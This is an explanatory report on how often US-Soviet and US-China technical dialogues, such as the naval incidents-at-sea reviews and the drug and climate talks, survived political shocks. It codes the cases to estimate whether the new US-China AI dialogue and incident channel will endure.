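# How often US-Soviet and US-China technical dialogues survive political shocks

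## What technical dialogues are and why their survival is forecast

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI), and to open a separate line for telling each other about serious AI incidents. Since the 1960s Washington has set up similar standing contacts with Moscow, and later with Beijing, through which officials or experts from the two governments deal with one technical subject, such as warship collisions, climate science, nuclear weapons or computer intrusions. These contacts are called technical dialogues, or channels. Rival governments need them most when relations are bad, which is also when they tend to break them off. After an invasion, a shot-down airliner or an unwelcome visit, one side calls off the next meeting, even though it had nothing to do with the dispute.

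Anyone who plans around the AI agreement therefore needs to estimate whether the dialogue will still meet, and the incident line still work, after the next crisis. The agreement's terms provide little basis for an estimate. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and did not define an incident, as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). China's announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), kept the term AI and was just as brief. The next crisis could be over Taiwan. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping asked for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and also told the American side to avoid "major disruptions" over Taiwan, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

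Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the September agreements were important because they created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. The groups can do this only if they keep meeting after a dispute begins.

### What a technical channel does

Most channels do one or more of four jobs: exchanging data, reviewing incidents, agreeing on rules and giving warning. The job matters to a forecaster because the damage from a suspension depends on which job the channel does.

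In an exchange of data, each government gives the other measurements, samples or methods and gets something comparable back. Much of the US-Soviet scientific cooperation of the 1970s worked this way. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, wants something similar for AI. In a speech on 10 November 2026, he said he expected the two sides to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is hard to find material that is useful to the other side and harmless to give away. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested beginning with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, and warned that distrust could hinder progress, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Suspending such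 an exchange does no immediate harm, but data series break off and specialists gradually lose touch.

Under the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA), officers of the two navies met each year to review incidents in which their ships or aircraft had come dangerously close. Complaints that would otherwise have gone through embassies and newspapers went to people who knew how ships operate. If such reviews stop, the encounters continue and nobody sorts out the misunderstandings.

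Rules tell each side what to expect of the other, such as how near a ship may come, what a signal means, and which events call for a message. The AI incident line does not yet have such rules. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what kind of incident would justify using the line or what each side would tell the other. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If he is right, the line will be of limited use until the two sides have agreed on some of these rules, and suspending the talks early would make it less useful even if it stayed connected.

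One job of technical dialogues is to pass warnings. An essay in Lawfare recounts that the Soviet embassy in Washington still relied on a telegraph runner to collect its messages during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that the two governments agreed to set up a hotline the following year because ordinary diplomacy had proved too slow. A warning line may matter for only a few hours in a decade, and its failure is harder to notice in advance than a missed meeting because a broken line looks the same as an unused one. To address this, Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes an AI line that is narrow, voluntary and limited to technical information, and that the two sides use regularly when there is no emergency. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also argues that Washington and Beijing should make a habit of talking before a crisis.

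### Who takes part

Technical dialogues usually include both specialists and diplomats, but the two governments do not always send the same mixture. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra, a White House adviser, and Seth Center, a State Department official. China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch for that reason.

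The difference reflects what each government wanted from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington saw the talks as a specialised channel for managing AI risk, led jointly by the National Security Council and the State Department. Beijing gave supporting roles to its science, planning, internet and industry agencies and, as with earlier climate talks, saw the dialogue as both a technical discussion and a "cooperation pillar" of the wider relationship.

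This partly explains why a quarrel about Taiwan can stop talks on another subject. If a government regards the meeting itself as a sign of good relations, cancelling it is an easy and visible way to show anger. China did so in 2022, when it suspended talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2023 China's vice president, Han Zheng, told the American climate envoy, John Kerry, that China would work with the United States on global warming as long as Washington met its political demands. *A timeline of events leading up to this year's Biden-Xi summit* (Moritsugu 2023), an Associated Press chronology, records both episodes. A government that sees a channel mainly as a technical tool has less reason to suspend it in protest, though it may still drop it if it no longer thinks it useful.

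Which ministry runs a dialogue also matters. Bessent's Treasury led the American side in the first round of the new AI talks in mid-September 2026, and China's commerce ministry placed the round under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. A dialogue scheduled alongside trade talks may benefit when trade is going well and suffer when it is not.

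### Tracks 1, 1.5 and 2

Diplomats classify talks by the participants' official status. In Track 1, officials from each side speak for their governments. In Track 2, the participants are private citizens, such as professors, retired generals, former officials and research institute staff. Track 1.5 brings together serving officials and private experts. The officials often attend in a personal capacity so that their suggestions don't commit anyone.

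Only Track 1 can sign a rule, hand over a government's data or give a warning that the other side must take as official. Track 2 can try out ideas that officials cannot yet raise, and cancelling a conversation among professors is a weaker way for a foreign ministry to punish the other side. The longest-running Track 2 example on AI brings together Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The two have worked together since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Late in 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the power to decide to launch a nuclear war, and Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* attributes the groundwork to five years of these private discussions. But Brookings convened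 the talks and so has an interest in crediting them, and officials on both sides had their own reasons to want the agreement. It is clearer that the talks lasted. By the middle of 2026 one American participant, R. David Edelman, had taken part for seven years, according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Those years included the freeze of 2022 and a change of US administration.

Track 2 talks survive partly because less depends on them, so their survival is not evidence that official channels last. A forecaster who mixed them in with Track 1 talks would overestimate how likely a dialogue between governments is to survive.

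### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in similar past cases, and the reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster judges similar enough to use. Suppose a neighbour starts a weekly running group in January and wants to know whether it will still be meeting in June. The members' enthusiasm is a poor guide because people are usually keen in January, so it is better to begin with earlier groups. If twenty groups started in the same town in recent winters and seven lasted until June, the reference class is those twenty groups and the base rate is 7 in 20, or 35 percent.

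Now suppose the neighbour has hired a coach, and that five of the twenty earlier groups had one. Four of those five lasted. This narrower class gives a rate of 80 percent and fits the new group better, but its rate is less stable. One more failure among the five would have lowered it to 60 percent, while one more among the twenty would have lowered the overall rate only from 35 percent to 30. No rule settles which class to use. Forecasters usually start from a class large enough to give a steady rate, then adjust the estimate moderately for what is special about the new case.

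Forecasts for channels also require a choice between close comparisons and numerous ones, and here the choice is even harder. The closest match to the new AI Dialogue is the official US-China talks on AI that began in Geneva in May 2024 and held one round. They are the only case in the best-fitting reference class, and one case is too few to estimate a survival rate. Adding other US-China channels, and then US-Soviet ones, gives more cases, but each step brings in talks less like those on AI. Navies count ships that anyone can see, for instance, whereas an AI laboratory can keep a failure secret.

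Even a rough survival rate is a useful check on the current mood, because accounts of a summit describe a channel's first few weeks well but its next few years badly. In November 2022 Biden and Xi met for three hours in Bali to try to steady relations. Less than three months later a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted over the United States, and the Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, called off his trip to China. Before the next summit, a year after Bali, the China scholar Jude Blanchette rightly told Moritsugu that it rested on a stronger foundation, but that there were still "a lot of speed bumps" that could trip the two governments up at any point.

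Survival is also a modest measure of success, because a channel can outlast a crisis and still do little good. Shi Yinhong, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, observed in the same article that more frequent communication had not stopped either government from building up against the other. Survival still matters, because a channel that has already closed cannot help in a crisis.

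### The political shocks

A political shock, for the purpose of counting, is a dated event outside a channel's own work that damages relations, or a change of government that reverses policy. Fifteen of them supply most of the evidence. Five struck relations between Washington and Moscow:

- December 1979: Soviet troops invade Afghanistan.
- December 1981: Poland's communist government imposes martial law, with Soviet backing.
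- September 1983: a Soviet fighter shoots down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.
- March 2014: Russia annexes Crimea from Ukraine.
- February 2022: Russia begins its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Ten struck relations between Washington and Beijing:

- June 1989: the Chinese army kills protesters in and around Tiananmen Square in Beijing.
- July 1995 to March 1996: China fires missiles into the sea near Taiwan after the island's president visits the United States, and Washington sends two aircraft carrier groups.
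- May 1999: American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo.
- April 2001: a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot dies, and China holds the American crew for eleven days.
- October 2008: the Bush administration announces about $6.5 billion of arms sales to Taiwan.
- January 2010: the Obama administration announces a further $6.4 billion.
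- May 2014: US prosecutors charge five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies.
- January 2017: Donald Trump succeeds Barack Obama.
- August 2022: Pelosi visits Taiwan.
- January 2025: Trump succeeds Joe Biden.

The Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023 has no separate entry. The military channels that China had closed over Pelosi's visit were still shut at the time, so their continued closure cannot count as a second suspension.

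Changes of administration also need care, because a new government can let a channel lapse without a quarrel or an announcement, which makes the cause hard to establish. For example, Chen reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) that the September 2026 round was the first official US-China meeting devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office, a gap of some twenty months. But the Geneva talks had already gone eight months without a second round when Biden left the White House, so the change of president may have prolonged the lapse but did not start it.

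The dates also suggest roughly how soon the new channels will be tested. The list has ten US-China shocks between 1989 and 2025, or about one every four years, and the true rate is probably higher because the list includes only large ones. A channel founded in September 2026 will probably face at least one by 2030. One could come in January 2029, when a new president takes office because Trump cannot stand for a third term. The new president may not want to keep what Trump agreed with Xi.

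## Deciding what counts as a channel, a shock and a survival

A survival rate depends on how its author classified the cases. In August 2022 China announced that it was suspending cooperation with the United States against illegal drugs, and in January 2024 officials from the two countries met in a new drug working group. One person might record this as a seventeen-month break followed by a recovery. Another might conclude that the channel had stopped long before the crisis, because an older working group on drug intelligence had not met since 2018. A forecaster comparing cases across fifty years therefore has to set the rules before counting, and keep to them even when the result is awkward.

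### Coding a case step by step

To code a case is to turn its history into a few standard entries. The unit is the channel-shock pair, meaning one channel facing one political shock, so a channel that lived through four crises supplies four pairs. Coding a pair takes six steps:

1. List the channels alive on the date of the shock. A channel is alive if its agreement is in force, or if it has met before and neither government has closed it.
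2. Find the next due meeting, from the agreement if it sets a schedule and otherwise from the usual gap between meetings. If nothing was due in the following year and there was no working contact to observe, the shock did not test the channel and the pair drops out.
3. Record which government acted, and on what date.
4. Record the outcome within 12 months.
5. Count the months from the shock to the next meeting.
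6. Record the channel's state after five years.

The list in the first step has to come from agreements and old meeting records, because news of a crisis mostly covers the channels that stopped. In December 2022, four months after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, American and Chinese defence officials held a discussion under a 2014 memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities (Glaser 2023, *The Bali Summit*). China had not included that arrangement in its list of countermeasures. A coder who began with China's list would count eight stoppages out of eight and miss this channel, which kept working.

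The entry for who acted records what each side did, without assigning blame. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call by Kurt Campbell* (2022), Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy at the White House, said that China had chosen to cut off the channels. Beijing held that Pelosi's visit had forced it to respond. The two governments disagreed about the cause but agreed that China had stopped the meetings.

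Five words describe the results:

| Outcome | Meaning | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Continued | The channel holds its next due meeting on time or within six months of its date | A dated statement from either government that the meeting took place |
| Suspended | A government calls off a due meeting or stops contact because of the shock | A cancellation notice, or an official linking the missed meeting to the shock |
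| Revived | A suspended channel, or a named successor with the same remit, meets again | A dated meeting after the stoppage |
| Lapsed | The agreement expires or a government drops the body, and no successor appears within five years | An expiry date that passes without renewal, or a closure followed by five years without meetings |
| Hollowed out | The channel is formally alive, but for two years or more it misses due meetings or meets without doing its work | Missed dates that nobody explains, or meetings that lead to no data, cases or rules |

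An agreement to meet does not count as a revival. According to Glaser, the American and Chinese militaries apparently agreed in late 2022 to reschedule some of the meetings that China had called off over Pelosi's visit, but China dropped the plans when Washington announced new arms sales to Taiwan in early December. Counting that agreement as a revival would give a break of about four months, when the actual break lasted well over a year.

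Hollowing out is the hardest outcome to detect, since governments announce meetings but seldom announce that a meeting achieved nothing. The signs have to come from what happens outside the meetings. For drug cooperation, Vanda Felbab-Brown suggested several in her congressional testimony, *The limits of renewed US-China counternarcotics cooperation* (Brookings, 2024): whether China acts on American intelligence and shares its own, whether it arrests and prosecutes suspects, and how consistently it supervises its chemical companies. A science agreement would need different signs, such as samples or data that one side delivered to the other.

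### Cases that do not fit neatly

The COVID-19 pandemic stopped meetings even between governments on good terms. When it prevented a meeting, the due date moves to when travel or a video session became practical, and the delay is attributed to neither side. In 2020, the Chinese military did not appear for a maritime safety meeting that it was due to hold with the American military by video. Washington accused Beijing of failing to honour the agreement, while Beijing complained that the Americans had tried to force a meeting without an agreed agenda, according to the South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi’s Taiwan trip*. This counts as a missed meeting because the pandemic did not prevent a video session. It does not count as a suspension, because the dispute concerned the channel's own business and the two sides met again in 2021.

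A new body may replace an old one or operate alongside it. It counts as a successor only if it has the same remit and a government has tied it to the earlier cooperation. The drug working group of January 2024 qualifies because the White House's *Readout of the U.S.-PRC Bilateral Counternarcotics Working Group Inaugural Meeting* (2024) presents it as a result of the two presidents' decision to resume cooperation. In January 2026 the FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police, set up a separate counternarcotics group. CCTV News' *禁毒合作写入成果共识，中美还可以做更多事* (2026) reported that it is one of four joint groups, and that the others deal with online fraud, violent crimes against children and fugitives. The older intelligence group met the following month, so the FBI group did not replace an existing body and counts as a new channel.

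Some contacts never become public. Americans interviewed for *The 2022 Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (Scobell, Shao and colleagues, 2025) recalled unannounced meetings and messages between the US and Chinese governments that came close to an "almost daily rhythm". A lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence that a channel has stopped, so a body that does not publish its meetings is entered as "not known". Such rows stay in the table but are not used to measure how long breaks lasted.

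Official assurances that communication continues need the same caution. In August 2023 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, Wu Qian, said that communication between the US and Chinese militaries "has not stopped" (South China Morning Post, *China spells out ‘obstacles’ to resuming high-level military talks with the US*). But the three sets of military talks that China had called off a year earlier had still not resumed. Wu may well have been right about other contacts, such as a conference in Fiji that both militaries had attended that month, but his remark does not show that any particular channel was open.

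Finally, a government can suspend a channel that had already stopped meeting. If a channel had missed its meetings for two years or more before the shock, its row is marked "already idle" so that a forecaster can calculate the rates with and without such rows. Including them exaggerates the damage from the shock, but deleting them would discard any later revivals.

### Why changes of government have their own tally

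Changes of government go through the same six steps as crises, but their results are counted separately. A government that stops a channel in a crisis usually wants the other side to notice, whereas a new administration may neglect one without meaning anything by it. A combined survival rate would make channels look more vulnerable to crises than they are if new administrations neglected many of them, and less vulnerable if many handovers went smoothly.

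Unlike the next clash over Taiwan, the next change of president has a known date, so a forecast for the AI channels needs a separate rate for each kind of shock.

The drug intelligence group is a channel that continued through a change of government. It met in Shanghai in November 2024, two months before Trump returned to office, and next in Colorado Springs in February 2026, according to DEA's *U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration and the People’s Republic of China* (2026). That 15-month gap is normal for a group that used to meet about every two years. Between the two meetings, Trump doubled a tariff on Chinese goods from 10 to 20 percent, citing fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most American overdose deaths, and China called the tariffs bullying. That dispute does not count as a separate political shock because it arose from the channel's own subject.

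### The eight measures of August 2022

On 5 August 2022, days after Pelosi's visit, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published eight countermeasures under the title *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*. It "cancelled" three sets of military talks and "suspended" five fields of cooperation. The table below codes all eight in the ministry's order. Its seven columns apply equally to naval, scientific, climate, nuclear and cyber channels.

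| Channel | Shock | Next due meeting | Who acted | Outcome within 12 months | Months to next meeting | State after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre commanders' talks | Pelosi visit | No fixed date | China, 5 Aug 2022 | Suspended | More than 15 | Due Aug 2027 |
| Defence policy talks | Pelosi visit | 2022 (yearly) | China, 5 Aug 2022 | Suspended | More than 15 | Due Aug 2027 |
| Maritime safety meetings (MMCA) | Pelosi visit | 2022 (yearly) | China, 5 Aug 2022 | Suspended | More than 15 | Due Aug 2027 |
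| Return of illegal immigrants | Pelosi visit | No schedule | China, 5 Aug 2022 | Suspended | 19 at most (first known flight) | Due Aug 2027 |
| Legal assistance in criminal cases | Pelosi visit | No schedule | China, 5 Aug 2022 | Suspended | Not known | Due Aug 2027 |
| Work against transnational crime | Pelosi visit | No schedule | China, 5 Aug 2022 | Suspended | 18 (ministers' meeting) | Due Aug 2027; active in 2026 |
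| Counternarcotics | Pelosi visit | About 2020 (overdue) | China, 5 Aug 2022 | Suspended; already idle | 17 | Due Aug 2027; active in 2026 |
| Climate talks | Pelosi visit | No fixed date | China, 5 Aug 2022 | Suspended, then revived | 3 (envoys) | Due Aug 2027 |

The military rows are the simplest. China had never before called off the defence policy talks, which dated from 2005. Biden and Xi agreed to restore all three sets of talks at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023 (Sung, Tsering and colleagues, 2023), so each gap lasted at least fifteen months. Climate talks resumed much sooner, when the two countries' envoys met at the United Nations climate conference in Egypt in November 2022.

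Cooperation on returning migrants, legal assistance and fighting crime had no regular meetings, so the first joint act with a known date has to mark when each resumed. For returning migrants, this was a charter flight that landed in Shenyang on 30 March 2024. AP (2024) reported that the two governments had "quietly resumed" cooperation, but the date is unknown, so the interruption lasted at most nineteen months. The plane normally seats fourteen, and one small flight shows little more than that China had begun accepting people again.

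On transnational crime, the American homeland security secretary and China's police minister met in Vienna on 18 February 2024, according to ICAS's *Ties Stabilize While Negative Undercurrents Deepen*. By July 2026, police from China, the United States and the United Arab Emirates had arrested 276 people in raids on fraud operations in Dubai, according to Xinhua's *China-U.S. law enforcement cooperation yields tangible results* (2026).

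Legal assistance, by which prosecutors in one country obtain evidence from the other, has no such date. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to maintain communication on law enforcement* (2024) reported that China's police minister praised cooperation on "individual cases" in September 2024. The Straits Times' *China's top police chief and FBI director pledge closer law enforcement cooperation* (2026) reported that he and the director of the FBI promised closer cooperation in July 2026, and that the two countries had recently handed over fugitives despite having no extradition treaty. Both reports are evidence of police work but don't show that prosecutors' requests were moving again, so the entry stays "not known".

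### Counternarcotics

The Bilateral Drug Intelligence Working Group first met in Beijing in October 2002. Daniel Baldwin, who organised that meeting as an agent of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), recounts the group's history in *What Will It Take for the US and China to Slow Fentanyl*. The group had met nine times by 2018, about once every two years, so its tenth meeting was due around 2020.

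By then cooperation was fading, and each side blamed the other. China Daily (2024) dates the low point to May 2020, when the US Commerce Department put a Chinese police forensic institute that includes the national narcotics laboratory on a trade blacklist. Felbab-Brown attributes the decline to Beijing's disappointment that its 2019 ban on all fentanyl-type drugs had not brought the lower tariffs or eased rivalry it expected. By the end of 2021, in her account, China had lost interest in meaningful cooperation. Baldwin adds that COVID-19 disrupted routine contact. Whichever explanation matters most, the decline began at least two years before Pelosi landed in Taiwan.

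So the suspension cancelled little that was still scheduled, though it had some effect. Felbab-Brown argues that for the next year and a half China deliberately did not act against the networks that exported fentanyl ingredients. Some contact survived, however. In June 2023 the DEA told the Chinese police about a trafficking case, and Xinhua's *China firmly committed to global drug-control cooperation* (2026) reported that a Chinese court had since sentenced a father and son in a related case.

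Counternarcotics cooperation resumed in stages. The presidents agreed at Woodside to resume it, and Washington lifted its sanctions on the forensic institute. On 22 December 2023 China's foreign ministry said that the two countries' drug authorities were resuming regular communication (CGTN, 2023). The new Counternarcotics Working Group met in Beijing on 30 January 2024, and its senior officials met in Washington that July (White House, *Readout of the U.S.-PRC Bilateral Counternarcotics Working Group Senior Official Meeting*, 2024). The older intelligence group met on 12 and 13 November for the first time since 2018 (DEA, *Tenth Bilateral Drug Intelligence Working Group in Shanghai, China*, 2024).

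Under the rule on successors, the meeting of 30 January 2024 ended the suspension after seventeen months. Counting only the older group would make it twenty-seven. In August 2026 Chinese police arrested 21 people in a case that they had investigated jointly with the FBI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). Chinese state media have an obvious interest in advertising such successes, but the American announcement also credited the help of Chinese police, as CCTV News noted. This cooperation is enough to call the channel active rather than hollowed out, at least until the five-year entry is due in August 2027.

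### Eight stoppages from one decision

In eight rows of the table, a channel stopped because of the same decision, which one government announced in a single document. These rows are clustered, meaning that they share a cause, so together they provide less evidence than eight independent cases would.

The Chinese side described the measures as a package. The Shanghai scholars who worked with Scobell and colleagues wrote of "three cancellations" and "five suspensions", and took them as proof that Beijing treats the relationship as a whole. They argued that China will halt cooperation in unrelated areas when the United States threatens what China regards as its most basic interest. If they are right, China's decision to stop the talks on migrants or climate had little to do with the merits of those talks.

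Counting by channel can distort a rate when one crisis affects many channels. In an invented example with ten crises, nine affect two channels each and stop one of the two, while the tenth affects eight channels and stops them all. Counted by channel, 17 of 26 stopped, or 65 percent. If each crisis counts equally, the average is 55 percent. The difference comes entirely from the tenth crisis, in which a government decided to stop everything at once.

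Revivals cluster too, though less tightly than suspensions. The Woodside summit brought back the three military talks and counternarcotics together, so their long gaps largely reflect how long the two presidents took to reach a settlement. But the climate envoys were meeting again a year before Woodside, and the first known deportation flight came four months after it. As evidence, the eight rows are therefore worth little more than one case of suspension and somewhat more than one case of revival. A standard statistical correction reduces a cluster to a smaller effective number of cases, depending on how strongly its members are correlated. To apply it, a forecaster has to know which rows belong together, so the column for who acted also gives the date of the decision.

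## Naval safety talks: the 1972 US-Soviet and 1998 US-China agreements

The coding rules work best on channels with regularly scheduled meetings, and two naval safety agreements come closest to that. Under INCSEA and its US-China counterpart, the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), officers from the two sides should meet once a year, so a missed year is easy to see. INCSEA was the more reliable channel in the 1980s, but it no longer is. American and Chinese officers held their yearly session in Shanghai in November 2026, whereas the latest INCSEA review on public record took place in May 2021. Comparisons usually favour INCSEA because American and Soviet officers kept meeting through the worst years of the Cold War, while China has repeatedly broken off talks with the US military.

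### How INCSEA works

During the 1960s American and Soviet crews routinely harassed each other. Ships forced each other off course, aircraft flew low over decks, and gunners aimed their weapons in mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes at the carrier USS Essex, killing its whole crew. On 25 May 1972 US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the Soviet navy's commander, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) in Moscow.

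Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, goes through the rules article by article. The main ones are:

- Ships stay well clear of each other, and a ship that is watching another keeps far enough away not to endanger it.
- Ships do not obstruct a formation, or a vessel that is launching or landing aircraft.
- Crews do not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges.
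- Pilots approach the other side's ships and aircraft with caution and perform no aerobatics over ships.
- Ships in sight of each other use agreed signals, and each side warns sailors and pilots in advance of dangerous activities.

A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships. The 1972 agreement sets no minimum distance, because the Americans refused the Soviet negotiators' request for one. Whether a ship has stayed "well clear" is therefore a matter of judgement, and the two navies need a forum to discuss disagreements.

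A 2023 essay from the U.S. Naval Institute, a private association for naval professionals, describes how they did so. When a crew reported a dangerous manoeuvre, its navy quietly documented the case and, if it seemed worth raising, contacted the other side's commanders through the naval attaché, the officer who represents a navy at an embassy. Cases that needed discussion went to the yearly review, which the navies ran themselves, alternating between Moscow and Washington. American staff stamped the papers for US and Soviet eyes only. An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promising to punish him.

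The number of incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years, according to Pedrozo. During the 1973 Yom Kippur War, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. INCSEA was only part of the reason, because the two governments were also trying to improve relations generally in those years. But both navies clearly benefited from the agreement, which helps explain why they defended the reviews when relations soured.

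### The reviews of 1980 to 1985

In the spring of 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the US Navy sent a landing ship, the USS Harlan County, to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The Americans counted six Soviet violations of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) between 11 and 18 April and two more incidents by 26 April. The next review of the agreement was due in Moscow on 12 May.

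Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* describes the argument that followed in the Pentagon. The head of the US Navy, Admiral Thomas Hayward, considered postponing the review. Civilian officials had already considered delaying it because of Afghanistan, or moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna. On 29 April a senior admiral asked them to approve a ninety-day postponement if Hayward wanted one. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that Moscow could then claim Washington had breached the agreement and insist on renegotiating it. He added that the review was the proper place to seek redress for the *Harlan County*. His argument prevailed, and two weeks later the American delegation was in Moscow.

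INCSEA came close to suspension only five months into the crisis, and a legal point specific to this agreement prevented it. Cifrino would have had a much weaker legal argument if the dialogue had rested on a summit statement that didn't require a yearly review.

The Americans protested the invasion of Afghanistan by cutting back on the social events around the talks. They declined the lavish social programme outside Moscow, which annoyed their hosts, who kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. In 1979 the visiting Soviet officers had toured New York and Newport, but in 1981, under the new Reagan administration, they met at a reserve centre in Washington and visited the Smithsonian museums and a suburban home improvement store. In 1982, after Poland imposed martial law, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger forbade the American delegation to stay overnight outside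 Moscow. The talks remained cordial and took place every year.

The US-Soviet talks also changed how both navies behaved. Three weeks after the 1983 review, Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters that the Soviets had stopped a pattern of harassment after the Americans raised it at a yearly meeting. The US Navy had also changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints. Lehman was a hawk in an administration skeptical of agreements with Moscow, which makes his praise more persuasive.

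That September a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner. The Naval Institute essay does not describe the 1984 review separately, but it treats the reviews as an unbroken yearly series during a period when Washington had suspended all other contact between the two militaries. It mentions only one notable delay, in 1985, when Weinberger moved the review from May to November after a Soviet soldier in East Germany killed Major Arthur Nicholson of the US Army.

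Under the coding rules, a meeting held within six months of its scheduled date counts as continued, so the 1985 review narrowly qualifies. A stricter coder would call it a suspension followed by a revival. Nicholson's death is not among the fifteen shocks, and adding it because it delayed a meeting would mean selecting cases by their outcome. The table below includes it as an extra row, which forecasters should leave out of the main rate.

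### Crimea and the invasion of Ukraine

The review continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, and American and Russian delegates celebrated its fortieth anniversary in 2012. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. The two navies did not meet between November 2013 and June 2015, when they held talks at the US Sixth Fleet's headquarters in Naples, as The Moscow Times reported in *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Talks on Avoiding Accidental Clashes*. The review was about seven months late, too late to count as continued. Crimea is the obvious cause, but the article does not include an official explanation, so the table lists this case as "probably suspended, then revived".

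The reviews became regular again after Naples. Delegations met in Moscow in June 2016 and in Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017 (U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017)), then in Moscow in July 2018 and Washington in July 2019 (U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019)). COVID-19 prevented a meeting in 2020. The next review was in Moscow on 25 May 2021 (DefenseMirror's *U.S., Russian Navies Discuss Air, Naval Interceptions* (2021); U.S. Navy photograph caption (2021)).

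No later review is on public record, though five annual reviews have fallen due since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, counting the one for 2026. The lack of any record is stronger evidence that the reviews stopped than it would be for most channels, because the US military published notices of the reviews in 2017, 2019 and 2021 and had little reason to hide later ones.

The agreement is still in force. The Naval Institute essay described it as in place in December 2023. In October 2026, according to the Russian government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian embassy in Copenhagen complained that Denmark had refused to discuss a similar agreement, and said such agreements had long been in force between Russia and many NATO countries. The embassy was making a political point after a clash between a Danish helicopter and a Russian corvette in the Baltic, but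 Moscow would be unlikely to promote a type of agreement that it meant to abandon. INCSEA therefore counts as hollowed out rather than lapsed.

Other military contact has begun to recover. gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026) reported that Washington and Moscow agreed in February 2026 to restore high-level communication, which had stopped in the autumn of 2021. The agreement reopened a line between the American commander in Europe and the chief of the Russian general staff. As gCaptain described it, the agreement did not include naval reviews.

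INCSEA reviews have taken place less regularly since 2013 than they did in the early 1980s. All six reviews due from 1980 to 1985 took place, but seven of the fourteen due from 2013 to 2026 did, or seven of thirteen excluding the pandemic year. The invasion of Ukraine was also a harder test for the agreement than the invasion of Afghanistan. Soviet officers in 1980 could say that their navy had nothing to do with the war, but in 2022 Russian warships were firing missiles at Ukraine.

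### American and Chinese military contacts before 1998

In the 1980s the United States and China had a close military relationship aimed at the Soviet Union, with visits, technical exchanges and American arms sales, but no naval agreement. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, the United States suspended the contacts and the sales, and in February 1990 Congress wrote sanctions into law. Kan (2012), in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a record compiled for the US Congress, dates the return of contacts to the autumn of 1993, when the Clinton administration began to deal with China's leaders again at every level. The break lasted more than four years, the longest in the US-China military record, and the two militaries did not regain their earlier closeness afterwards.

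The Taiwan crisis of 1995 and 1996 was much less damaging. In May 1995 the commander of China's air force cut short a tour of the United States to protest the visa for Taiwan's president. But in March 1996, while China was firing missiles into the sea near Taiwan, a senior Pentagon health official visited China and signed a memorandum on military medicine. American and Chinese mapping agencies carried on a joint satellite survey that spring, and their working group held its ninth meeting in September. Contacts like these may have survived because so few people noticed them that cancelling them would have been useless as a protest.

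That December, during a visit by China's defence minister, the Pentagon gave China a draft agreement on safety at sea. Defense Secretary William Cohen signed the final version, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), in Beijing in January 1998.

### An agreement to hold meetings

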